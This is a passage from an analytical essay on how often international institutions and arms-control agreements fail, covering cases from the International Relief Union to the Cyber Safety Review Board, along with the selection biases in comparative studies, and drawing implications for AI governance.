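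The International Relief Union's *Report on the Activities of the Executive Committee* (1936) records that the Union had 30 members at the end of 1935, which had paid in 396,900 francs. That summer an earthquake devastated Baluchistan, then part of British India, and the committee telegraphed the Union's members for help. Seven governments sent a total of £2,522, including £1,000 each from Italy and New Zealand. The Union estimated the damage at £2.2 million, so it raised about £1 for every £870 of damage. It forwarded the money in August, about two months after the earthquake, and called this the first case of speedy mutual assistance among its members.

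The accounts were in excellent order. The auditor praised the committee for spending only 709 francs on its meetings, out of a budget of 3,500. The Union's central office cost about 3,100 francs for the year, and another 2,500 went to a journal on the study of disasters. Someone who checked only for regular meetings, audited accounts and annual reports would have thought the Union healthy.

Schemper attributes the Union's weakness to rising nationalism, lack of money and rivalry between humanitarian organisations. Irwin also stresses fierce opposition from several governments, particularly the United States, which never joined. The Americans were the most important donors. After the 1923 earthquake in Japan, they gave more than $20 million, nearly two thirds as much as all other countries combined. They could send aid through the American Red Cross on their own terms and receive the diplomatic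 credit for it. National Red Cross societies also had their own federation, founded in 1919, which helped coordinate their relief work. Ciraolo's plan would have required governments to pay for relief that the richest of them already provided without the Union.

War made the International Relief Union's work harder still. During the fighting between China and Japan, it considered helping famine victims in several Chinese provinces, but resolved that it could act only in strict neutrality and after approaching the governments involved. By the Second World War it was all but defunct, though it continued to exist legally for much longer. New Zealand withdrew in 1964, and the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *International Convention and Statute establishing an International Relief Union*, an entry in the country's treaty register, still lists the convention as in force. The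 UN did not create an office to coordinate disaster relief until December 1971, according to UIA's *Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Coordinator (UNDRO)*.

### How many organisations are "zombies"

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure how common bodies like the Relief Union are. The political scientist Julia Gray studied 70 organisations that had a secretariat and aimed at free trade among their members, between 1948 and 2013. For each year she put each organisation into one of three groups:

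- An organisation was alive if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted.
- It was a zombie if it still showed some activity but its members traded less than predicted.
- It was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or marked it as inactive.

Organisations were alive in about 52 percent of the yearly observations, zombies in nearly 38 percent and dead in about 10 percent. An organisation that spent ten years alive and ten as a zombie counts towards the first two figures, so 38 percent is not the share of organisations that ended up as zombies.

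The label "zombie" also depends heavily on the trade model, which uses the size of two countries' economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past to predict how much they will trade. Gray reasons that countries trading less than predicted must face some obstacle, perhaps a political one, that a working trade organisation ought to have reduced. But an organisation whose members traded very little at first could double their trade and still fall short of the prediction, while one that did nothing could meet it because its members already traded heavily.

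Some organisations succeed at tasks they were not created for. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade, but it intervened in Liberia's civil war in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray tested whether such changes of mission altered her results and found they made little difference.

Gray argues that organisations become zombies when they cannot attract good staff or do not let them act. She measured the difficulty of attracting staff by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees in difficult cities. Organisations with headquarters in such cities were less likely to be alive, and so were those whose officials had little independent authority. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for instance, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. Guyana later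 became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, crime rose, and a 2012 review found that the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. These findings are correlations, and a troubled region could produce both a difficult city and a weak organisation. Gray controlled for members' wealth and conflicts, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

A dormant organisation can also become active again. In 2012, the Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, held its first full meeting in 18 years. Gray's later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026), argues that stagnation is not necessarily failure, because an organisation that keeps meeting preserves legal authority and experience that its members may want when politics changes. This is a fair point about organisations whose members might return. But the Relief Union kept its legal authority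 for decades, and when governments finally wanted a coordinator, they built a new one inside the UN.

### Abolished: a board for cyber incidents

In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had broken into US government agencies through a software update from the company SolarWinds. President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity the following May, and the Cyber Safety Review Board opened in February 2022. Barnabi notes in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that the board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Experts from government agencies and private companies would examine a serious breach and recommend how to prevent the next one.

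The cyber board borrowed the method of air accident investigation but had little of the legal protection. Congress established the transport board in law, with its own investigators and the power to compel evidence. The cyber board's members were part-time and could not compel anyone to testify. MeriTalk reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, managed and funded the cyber board. CISA described it as an advisory body with "a direct path" to the secretary and the President, but that access helps only while they want its advice. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it a limited power to demand evidence, but Congress did not do so.

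Even so, the board produced some forceful work. Its 2024 report on the summer 2023 hacking of Microsoft's email service concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

The Cyber Safety Review Board lasted less than three years. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting secretary of homeland security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board, in a memo citing the department's commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". According to Cybersecurity Dive, the board had recently begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, a China-backed hacking group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that some observers had seen the board as one of CISA's few bright spots. The Office of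 Senator Mark Warner (2025) announced in May that senators had written to the department asking it to restore the board.

The memo removed the board's members but left the executive order in place, so a secretary could appoint new members without waiting for Congress. The board would therefore be easier to restore than a repealed law, though it was just as easy to dismantle.

The episode is mainly evidence of what happens when a government copies an institution's function without its legal basis. It is little evidence of whether accident investigation works for software, because the board was closed in a general clearance and nobody had to show that it was doing badly. A law doesn't guarantee survival either, since aviation's own Air Safety Board was created by an act of Congress and lasted an even shorter time before Roosevelt abolished it in 1940. But officials who want a similar board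 for AI incidents would be unwise to create it by executive order and assume that it will be as permanent as the transport board.

### Abolished: insurance against pandemics

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had substantial funding and a secure parent institution, but it failed because of its payout terms. Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, and much of the money to fight it arrived late. In 2016 the Bank announced the facility, which was meant to send funds to poor countries early in an outbreak.

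Part of the facility was insurance, which Japan and Germany helped to pay for. In 2017 investors bought $320 million of bonds, and the Bank arranged a further $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors earned high interest while no pandemic occurred. If a pandemic met the conditions in the contract, they would lose some or all of their money, and poor countries would receive it.

Investors would take on this risk only if the conditions for losing their money were indisputable. The contract therefore set thresholds for deaths, countries affected and case growth, along with a twelve-week waiting period. For Ebola, at least 20 people had to die in a second country. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but very few died across the border, so the insurance paid nothing. A separate, smaller cash fund did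 send money.

Covid-19 met the payout conditions on 31 March 2020, three months after China had reported the first cases to the World Health Organization. The insurance then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each. The Bank dropped its plan for a second round of bonds and closed the facility in April 2021. The Pandemic Fund, which governments launched at the Bank in 2022, mainly gives grants to help countries prepare, so it serves only part of the facility's original purpose.

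The precise conditions that made the insurance possible to sell also made it slow to pay out. The facility operated for almost three years before the Bank closed it, but it did not do what its founders had promised. An emergency fund for AI accidents would face the same choice between a trigger that investors can verify and one that releases money early enough to help.

### How often international organisations end

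*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) contains the broadest record of abolished institutions. It covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni made the count because researchers had mostly studied a few long-lived organisations and concluded that such bodies rarely die. This is another case of selection on the outcome. For example, the large literature on why NATO outlived the Cold War contains few comparisons with alliances that broke up.

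"Ceased to exist" includes several quite different endings. An organisation that showed no activity for ten years counts as dead, even if its treaty is still valid on paper. So does one that merged with another, or that gave way to a successor with a substantially different membership or mandate. The breakdown below accounts for 217 of the 218:

| How the organisation ended | Number | Share of all 561 |
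|---|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 | 11% |
| Members dissolved it | 58 | 10% |
| It fell into disuse | 48 | 9% |
| It merged or another body absorbed it | 40 | 7% |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 | 1% |
| Unknown | 6 | 1% |

If mergers and replacements do not count as failures, the figure drops by half, to 110 organisations, or about 20 percent of those founded. Members dissolved 58, let 48 lapse and allowed four treaties to expire. This lower figure omits some bodies that plainly failed, such as the League of Nations, which is excluded because the UN succeeded it.

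Treating every closure as a failure is too harsh, because an organisation can close when it has done its job. Two relief bodies that grew out of the Second World War have closed, but neither should count as a failure. The United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration helped war victims from 1943, before the UN itself existed. An agreement that the UN General Assembly (1948) approved records that the administration had completed its operations and would give its remaining assets to the new UN children's fund. The International Refugee Organization took over part of its work. According to UN Archives Geneva, governments set that organisation up in 1946 as a temporary agency, and its council dissolved it in 1952. The UN's refugee agency continued many of its activities.

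The 218 organisations that ended did so at an average age of 23, and only 47 of them ended within ten years of their founding. The record covers bodies founded up to 2005 and follows them to 2015, so every organisation could have reached its tenth year, and about 92 percent did. Survival for ten years is therefore common among organisations that manage to open. But surviving that long, as the Relief Union did, is a weaker achievement than lasting reform, which also requires that a body keep its main powers.

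Crises end some international institutions and lead governments to create others. About 29 percent of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, 5 percent in the 1980s, and 18 percent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Governments also founded many organisations just after each world war, so looking only at foundings gives an incomplete picture of how war affected international cooperation.

Technical organisations survived more often than economic or security ones. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929, including two of the 19 technical ones, six of the ten economic ones and both security ones. These numbers are small, but technical and scientific bodies also ended less often than economic ones over the full two centuries. Security bodies ended more often than economic ones once Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excluded mergers and replacements from the count. Telecommunications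 and postal agencies survived both world wars because countries on every side needed compatible systems and gave up little to get them. An AI body that wrote measurement standards would resemble these agencies more closely than would one that policed military projects.

The same data provide a baseline for judging the list of 33 institutions that writers on AI prefer. Of the 31 that opened, 30 (97 percent) still exist, whereas 61 percent of the 561 organisations in the historical record survived to 2015. Organisations with global membership are a fairer comparison, since most of the models on the list are global or nearly so. About 72 percent of these global organisations survived, and at that rate about 22 of the 31 would still exist.

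Writers on AI probably do choose survivors more often than chance would, but by less than the gap between 97 and 61 percent suggests. They name important organisations, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that members dissolve major organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones. It identified only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815. Their favoured list also includes informal clubs and UN offices, which the historical record leaves out.

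### In force without the intended effect

An institution can survive, meet and spend its budget without changing the problem it was set up to solve. Finding out how common this is requires measuring what institutions changed. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise the largest attempt, which they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, of which only about 82 gave enough detail to be combined. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that they analysed 53 treaties.

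The team sorted the treaties into six policy areas. In trade and finance, the combined evidence showed that treaties had their intended effects. In the other five areas (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), it showed no significant effect in the intended direction. These results are for whole policy areas, so they do not mean that five in six treaties fail, and some treaties in the five areas may work well.

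A finding of no measurable effect can also mean that the evidence is too thin. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties either have not worked or lack rigorous studies showing that they did. The team's method may have widened the contrast. To combine results on outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result to a z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. More data reduces that uncertainty, so the same effect produces a larger z-statistic. Trade economists can often draw on thousands of pairs of countries, while researchers studying a security treaty may have only a few dozen cases.

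The study's most striking example is the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Evaluations associated it with worse human rights practices, no improvement in health, and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. That would explain why the treaty didn't help, but it doesn't easily explain an increase in child labour. Nearly every country has joined, so researchers have almost no non-members for comparison. Monitors may also have become better at finding abuses over the same years. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the convention harmed children, though it gives little support to the belief that it protected them.

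The team also compared four features of treaty design outside trade and finance. Only enforcement seemed to help. The team counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement.

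This result is a concern for proposals that rely mainly on AI developers or governments reporting what they do. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The evidence supports a more cautious conclusion, because governments accept penalties when they already intend to comply, so treaties with enforcement might have done better even without the penalties. Enforcement can also depend on reporting, since a committee cannot punish a breach it never learns about.

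The team also found that treaties from smaller negotiations seemed to have larger effects, perhaps because the need for consensus among many governments weakens the text. Yet Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with more members were less likely to die. A large membership may help an organisation survive while making it harder for members to agree on anything demanding. The team found larger effects, too, when researchers measured from a treaty's signing rather than its entry into force. It suggests that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, but governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change.

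Gray classified nearly 38 percent of her observations of trade organisations as zombies. This is compatible with the good results for trade treaties because the studies measured different things. Poirier, Hoffman and their colleagues examined whether treaties moved outcomes in the right direction on average, while Gray examined whether the members of each organisation reached a predicted level of trade. A few powerful agreements could produce a good average even if many organisations accomplish little.

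### Why there is no single failure rate

Put side by side, the three studies have very little in common except their interest in failure:

| Study | Sample | What counts as failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 intergovernmental organisations founded 1815–2005 | No longer existing by 2015, including mergers and replacements | 39% of organisations |
| Gray | 70 trade organisations, observed yearly from 1948 to 2013 | Active while members trade less than predicted (zombie), or inactive (dead) | 38% zombie and 10% dead, as shares of yearly observations |
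| Poirier and Hoffman | 53 treaties, in evaluations that the team could combine | No significant effect in the intended direction | 5 of 6 policy areas |

The figures of 39 percent dead and 38 percent zombies cannot meaningfully be added to show that three quarters of institutions fail. One figure counts organisations and the other counts years in the lives of organisations, many of which appear in both studies. The definitions overlap too. One study classes a body as dead if it stops meeting for more than ten years, and the other may count it as a zombie before then. The studies also use different rules for what counts as a single organisation. Governments in Central Asia reorganised their economic community under a new name in 2001. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treated it as the same body, whereas Gray counted differently named versions separately.

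None of the three studies selected institutions because they followed a crisis, and most of the institutions they cover probably didn't follow one. Governments founded many of them to standardise postal rates, manage rivers or lower tariffs. Institutions founded after a crisis might be more durable than these, because they begin with public support, or less durable, because their founders rushed and that support fades.

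The datasets would also miss most of the failures described here. The biological weapons protocol never became an organisation, the Cyber Safety Review Board belonged to one country, and the pandemic facility was part of the World Bank. Only the International Relief Union, which had member states and a headquarters in Geneva, fits the definition of an intergovernmental organisation.

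## Comparisons that include failures

Besides the individual warnings that Hatz found in the nuclear literature, researchers have compiled several sets of cases that include both successes and failures. They compiled most of these sets with AI in mind, and what readers can learn from each set depends mainly on how the researchers chose the cases.

### Forty-four attempts to limit weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) has the longest list of cases graded as successes or failures. It covers attempts to restrain a weapon by law, treaty or unspoken understanding, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. An attempt counts as successful if it restrained what states actually developed, built, deployed or used, with or without a treaty. A treaty that nobody obeyed is therefore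 a failure.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the outcomes to how desirable and feasible control was. States want to control a weapon when it seems horrible and has limited military value. A weapon can seem horrible because it wounds cruelly, kills civilians or threatens political stability. Military value usually matters more, which is why states gave up blinding lasers but not nuclear weapons.

Arms control is feasible when states can agree on a clear limit, follow it in practice, check that others do the same, and succeed with few participants. Rules to protect merchant ships from submarines were hard to follow in practice. A submarine that surfaced to warn a crew gave up its main protection, so navies abandoned the rules in wartime.

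The appendix to the paper summarises 44 attempts. Grouping its verdicts gives this tally:

| Outcome | As coded in 2022 | Recoded for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | 15 |
| Largely successful | 9 | 7 |
| Mixed or partial | 4 | 6 |
| Short-lived, collapsed or ended | 6 | 7 |
| Failed | 6 | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 44 | 44 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 12 (29 percent) failed, lasted only briefly or collapsed. Events since 2022 change three entries. Scharre and Lamberth coded the series of US-Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons, from 1972 to New START, as one success. New START has since expired without a successor, so that entry now belongs with the ABM and INF treaties, which they coded as successes that later collapsed.

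The bans on landmines and cluster munitions have also weakened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions convention. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) points out that Russia and Ukraine never joined that convention and have both used cluster munitions openly. Recoding both bans from "largely successful" to "mixed" is a judgement call. The share of bad outcomes is 32 percent after this recoding, and would be 37 percent if both bans counted as failures.

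The share also depends on how the list groups agreements. Five agreements on long-range weapons, including SALT II, which never took effect, are in one entry, while the ABM and INF treaties each have their own.

Because the list includes failures, it can be used to compare how often attempts with different aims succeeded. Of the ten attempts with known outcomes that aimed only to prevent unnecessary suffering, one failed. Of the eight that aimed only to reduce civilian casualties, five failed or were short-lived. This fits the argument about military value. A bullet that leaves glass in a wound is no more useful in battle than an ordinary bullet, whereas bombing cities and sinking merchant ships seemed like ways to win wars.

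Only one of the seven attempts without a legally binding agreement turned out badly, compared with 11 of the other 34. That one was a series of proposed bans on submarines, which governments never ratified. The other six were informal arrangements or unspoken understandings. This comparison is misleading and doesn't show that governments should avoid treaties, because informal failures are probably missing from the list. A broken treaty leaves a text and a list of signatories, but an unspoken understanding that broke down leaves very little for a researcher to find.

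Later attempts also look better than earlier ones. In the original coding, eight of the 16 attempts from before 1945 turned out badly, compared with four of the 25 since then. Governments may have learned to write better agreements, but the later agreements have also had less time to fail, and no war between great powers has tested them.

The appendix does not score the attempts for desirability or feasibility. Scharre and Lamberth judged both case by case, knowing how each attempt had ended, and they explain exceptions by adding factors. For example, they argue that simple rules work best, but that complicated US-Soviet treaties succeeded because only two countries had to agree. This may well be right, but the cases that suggested an explanation can't also be an independent test of it.

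Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, since "no AI" is a much less clear line than "no gas", but they think states might agree to limit particular uses. Because technical details change, they also advise writing early rules around what a weapon is meant to do, on the model of the ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently.

### Weapons that nobody tried to limit

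Scharre and Lamberth call arms control "the exception rather than the rule", but the list in their appendix can't show how exceptional it is, because it leaves out every weapon that states adopted without trying to limit it. It also omits some attempts that failed, including the American plan of 1946 and the draft protocol on biological weapons. The list therefore doesn't support the conclusion that arms control works about 70 percent of the time.

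A new dataset could help fill the first gap. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) documents when each state adopted 31 important military technologies, from small arms to ballistic missiles. A researcher could match these technologies to proposals for controlling them and count how many spread without any such proposal.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that an arms race costs both sides money and often leaves them about as strong relative to each other as before, so an agreement to stop should benefit both. The usual explanation for why such agreements are rare is that each side fears secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government could let in enough inspectors to prove that it was complying. But those inspectors would also see other things, such as weak points in its defences.

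In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first state will keep its promise if:

chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming

The secret effort may succeed, with probability *λ*, which exposes it by revealing the new weapon. If it doesn't succeed, monitors may still detect it, with probability *τ*. The chance of exposure in any period is therefore *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*).

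Suppose the deal is worth 10 to the first state, a new weapon would be worth 60, arming costs 1, and *λ* is 0.1. The expected gain from arming, minus its cost, is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The chance of exposure must then be at least 5/10, or 0.5, which requires *τ* to be at least 0.44. But suppose any monitoring above 0.3 would reveal so much that the other state would rather attack than keep the deal. Then no level of monitoring satisfies both states, so they go on arming.

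In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. The states can make a deal without inspectors if satellites and spies can provide enough monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They chose these settings to differ in period, weapons and type of state, and each includes failed attempts at arms control. Between the wars, France wanted inspections to make sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspections would expose its own military weaknesses. The powers limited only large warships, which they could count without inspectors. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure indicates how much the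 theory might explain, but not how often arms control fails.

If Coe and Vaynman are right, the 41 graded attempts are a favourable sample, because governments seldom spend years negotiating over a weapon they have no hope of monitoring. The attempts on the list therefore tend to concern weapons that are easier to control, and an AI treaty might be harder than the average case.

### Twenty-four technologies, with or without an agreement

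In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) started with weapons instead of treaties to avoid choosing cases by outcome. They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as vehicles for weapons, since the industrial revolution, and looked for agreements or failed talks on each. This produced 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time.

They coded each episode on two questions. One was whether outsiders could tell the military version from the civilian one, as they can with a battleship and a cargo ship. The other was how widely the armed forces and the economy used the technology, since inspectors will learn more secrets when a technology is widely used.

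| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | Widely | 16 | Many |
| No | Narrowly | 6 | 3 |
| No | Widely | 5 | 1 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same zone, because software hides its purpose and because armies and businesses will use it for almost everything. They suggest that governments limit harmful behaviour instead of the technology, although this means responding only after the damage is done.

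The pattern is suggestive, but the dead zone contains only five episodes, and Vaynman and Volpe did not rate the success of the agreements they found. Their verdicts can therefore differ from those of Scharre and Lamberth. The United States and the Soviet Union held three failed rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe count this as a failure to agree, but Scharre and Lamberth count the same period as a success because both countries held back from pursuing the weapons anyway. Readers could therefore get opposite impressions from accurate citations of the two verdicts.

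Even a well-matched pair of cases can have two explanations. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missile launchers in 1972. Coe and Vaynman emphasise that each side had become better at monitoring the other on its own, which reduced the need for inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe stress that the rockets had changed. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence report that credits these differences. But satellites and rockets were both changing at the time, so one pair of cases isn't enough to show how much each contributed.

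Vaynman and Volpe explain in their online appendix that they left components and supporting technologies, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, off their list. These would have fallen into the dead zone and made their theory look stronger. But governments had little reason to limit such useful goods, so the absence of a treaty would not show that control was impossible. The exclusion was sensible, though it means the study provides little evidence about a treaty to limit AI chips, which several AI proposals envisage.

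### Inspections in 128 treaties

Wan and colleagues used an Uppsala University database to sort 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. In the strongest form of oversight, an independent body can check compliance. In the next, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. Other treaties only let members raise concerns with one another, and nearly 40 percent provide for no oversight. Governments concluded 17 treaties with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

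Wan and colleagues call treaties without oversight fragile, but they coded each treaty's rules, not its results. Scharre and Lamberth rate the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using poison gas as at least largely successful, though neither has formal verification. An army can usually tell when an enemy is using gas against it. Inspectors matter more for weapons that a country can build in secret, which probably include AI systems.

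The fall from 17 to zero is in new treaties, and inspections continue under older ones such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The zero may also depend on how the treaties were coded. A 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept IAEA inspections, which another coder might count as independent verification. Still, a drop this steep is a reason to doubt that states would agree to the methods of the 1990s today.

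For military AI, Wan and colleagues recommend copying the process that produced the cluster munitions convention. Willing states agreed on a goal, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting so that no country had a veto, and included campaign groups. More than 100 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Although the team counted 128 treaties, it bases its main recommendation on this one success. To support it, they would need to show that negotiations run this way succeed more often than others. A database of finished treaties can't show this because it omits the negotiations that collapsed.

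### Smaller sets

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive goods. It covers the purpose, powers and governance of each, along with a case of non-compliance, so the comparison includes failures in even the admired arrangements. For example, Syria used chemical weapons despite joining the convention, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to Wassenaar's control lists.

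Their main lesson is that verification is essential. They contrast the two inspectorates with the Biological Weapons Convention, under which a huge Soviet programme went undetected. But their own account of Iran weakens the contrast, because an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002 and IAEA inspectors only helped to confirm the breach afterwards. All five arrangements also came into operation, so comparing them cannot show why others never do.

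In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asked how a treaty limiting AI should end and compared eight treaties or groups of treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, including the collapsed ABM Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole agreement because it has done its job. Most of their exit rules cover members that want to leave early.

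Finke proposes a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax them. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. These ideas rest mostly on reasoning about AI. Since none of the eight treaties had a test for completion, comparing them can't show whether such a test would have helped the ABM Treaty survive.

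*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares four technologies that raised similar questions in recent decades: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer matches each to a kind of AI. A nuclear-style regime might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, while low-risk AI could follow the internet's looser model. Vermeer is wary of using encryption as a model for AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain. Because the comparison has only one technology for each model, it cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the technology.

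Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on many international regimes to weigh a single AI organisation against several smaller ones. They used slow and disappointing cases as readily as successes. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. They chose examples to illustrate their arguments rather than by a rule, and such examples can become outdated. Their model of a powerful central body was the WTO, whose appeals body had lost its quorum two months before the paper appeared at a conference.

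Voluntary restraint by scientists has a mixed record too. In 1940 American physicists began to withhold papers on fission, and in 1974 biologists paused some DNA experiments before the Asilomar meeting. Later efforts achieved less. Biology journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers that could help someone make a weapon, but they rarely rejected any. In 2006 a synthetic biology conference dropped a planned vote on security rules. The earlier efforts responded to a vivid danger, involved a small field and had the support of eminent scientists. With so few cases, most of them from biology, nobody can tell which of these advantages mattered most. How well each effort worked is also uncertain, since Grace judged even the physicists' campaign a limited success at best.

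### Technologies that states left alone

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, which are a different kind of missing case. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans to use radioactive dust as a weapon, and nobody built Edward Teller's proposed bomb of 10,000 megatons. Maas later counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed checking.

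These cases suggest that survivorship bias can also make people too pessimistic. Weapons cancelled before anyone built them are less well known than weapons in use, and writers who overlook them make restraint look rarer than it was.

How much the list supports optimism depends on why each project stopped. Giving up a weapon that works is stronger evidence of restraint than giving up one that is useless or too expensive. Maas acknowledges that the motives are often hard to establish, and some of the explanations are doubtful. For example, the essay attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries surely mattered too.

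Maas also selected these cases because restraint occurred, so we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs. That would require a list of dangerous technologies that people considered building, including those they built. Maas thinks restraint would be harder for AI than for many of the technologies in these cases, partly because AI earns money at every stage of its development, whereas some of the abandoned projects offered nothing useful until they were finished.

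### What each comparison can show

| Comparison | Cases | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre and Lamberth | 44 attempts at arms control | How attempts with different aims turned out | How often states try at all |
| Coe and Vaynman | 3 settings, with several negotiations | How fear of exposing secrets blocked agreements | How often it is the main obstacle |
| Vaynman and Volpe | 24 technologies, 29 episodes | Which kinds of weapon attract agreements | Whether the agreements worked |
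| Wan and colleagues | 128 treaties | How oversight rules changed over time | Whether oversight made treaties succeed |
| Wasil and colleagues | 5 arrangements | How members of working regimes cheat | Why some regimes never start |
| Finke | 8 treaties or groups of treaties | How treaties handle withdrawal | Whether a test for completion would help |
| Vermeer | 4 technologies | Which models have been tried | Whether the model caused the result |
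| Cihon and colleagues | Many regimes, chosen as illustrations | What can go wrong with a central body | How often it goes wrong |
| Maas | About 160 candidate technologies | That restraint takes many forms | How common restraint is |

None of these comparisons starts from crises, so none can test the claim that a disaster involving AI would produce a lasting institution. In most of them, the researchers also knew the outcomes, and often the lesson for AI, when they chose and described the cases.

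### The missing study

A better study would begin with a list of crises that researchers chose without looking at what followed, because people remember some disasters mainly for the reforms they led to. The list could include every industrial accident, epidemic and international confrontation between 1945 and 2010 that passed a fixed threshold, such as a number of deaths. Near misses would need a different threshold, perhaps the amount of press coverage in the first month.

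The researchers would then search for every serious attempt to create a rule or institution in response. They might count an attempt as serious if a government or an official body made a written proposal within five years of the crisis. Crises that led to no proposal would stay in the data as zeros. Part of this work is already done for arms control. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every agreement proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect, and gives any dates of signature and entry into force. For accidents and epidemics, someone would have to search parliamentary records and the archives of international organisations.

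The researchers would code each attempt as stillborn, dormant, abolished, or still operating with its main powers after ten years. A crisis in 2010 could have led to a proposal as late as 2015, and the ten years would then have ended in 2025, so every case would have had time to mature unless the institution opened long after it was proposed. The researchers would separately record whether the institution reduced the problem. They would also need to include comparable dangers that had produced no recent crisis, to find out how often institutions appear without one.

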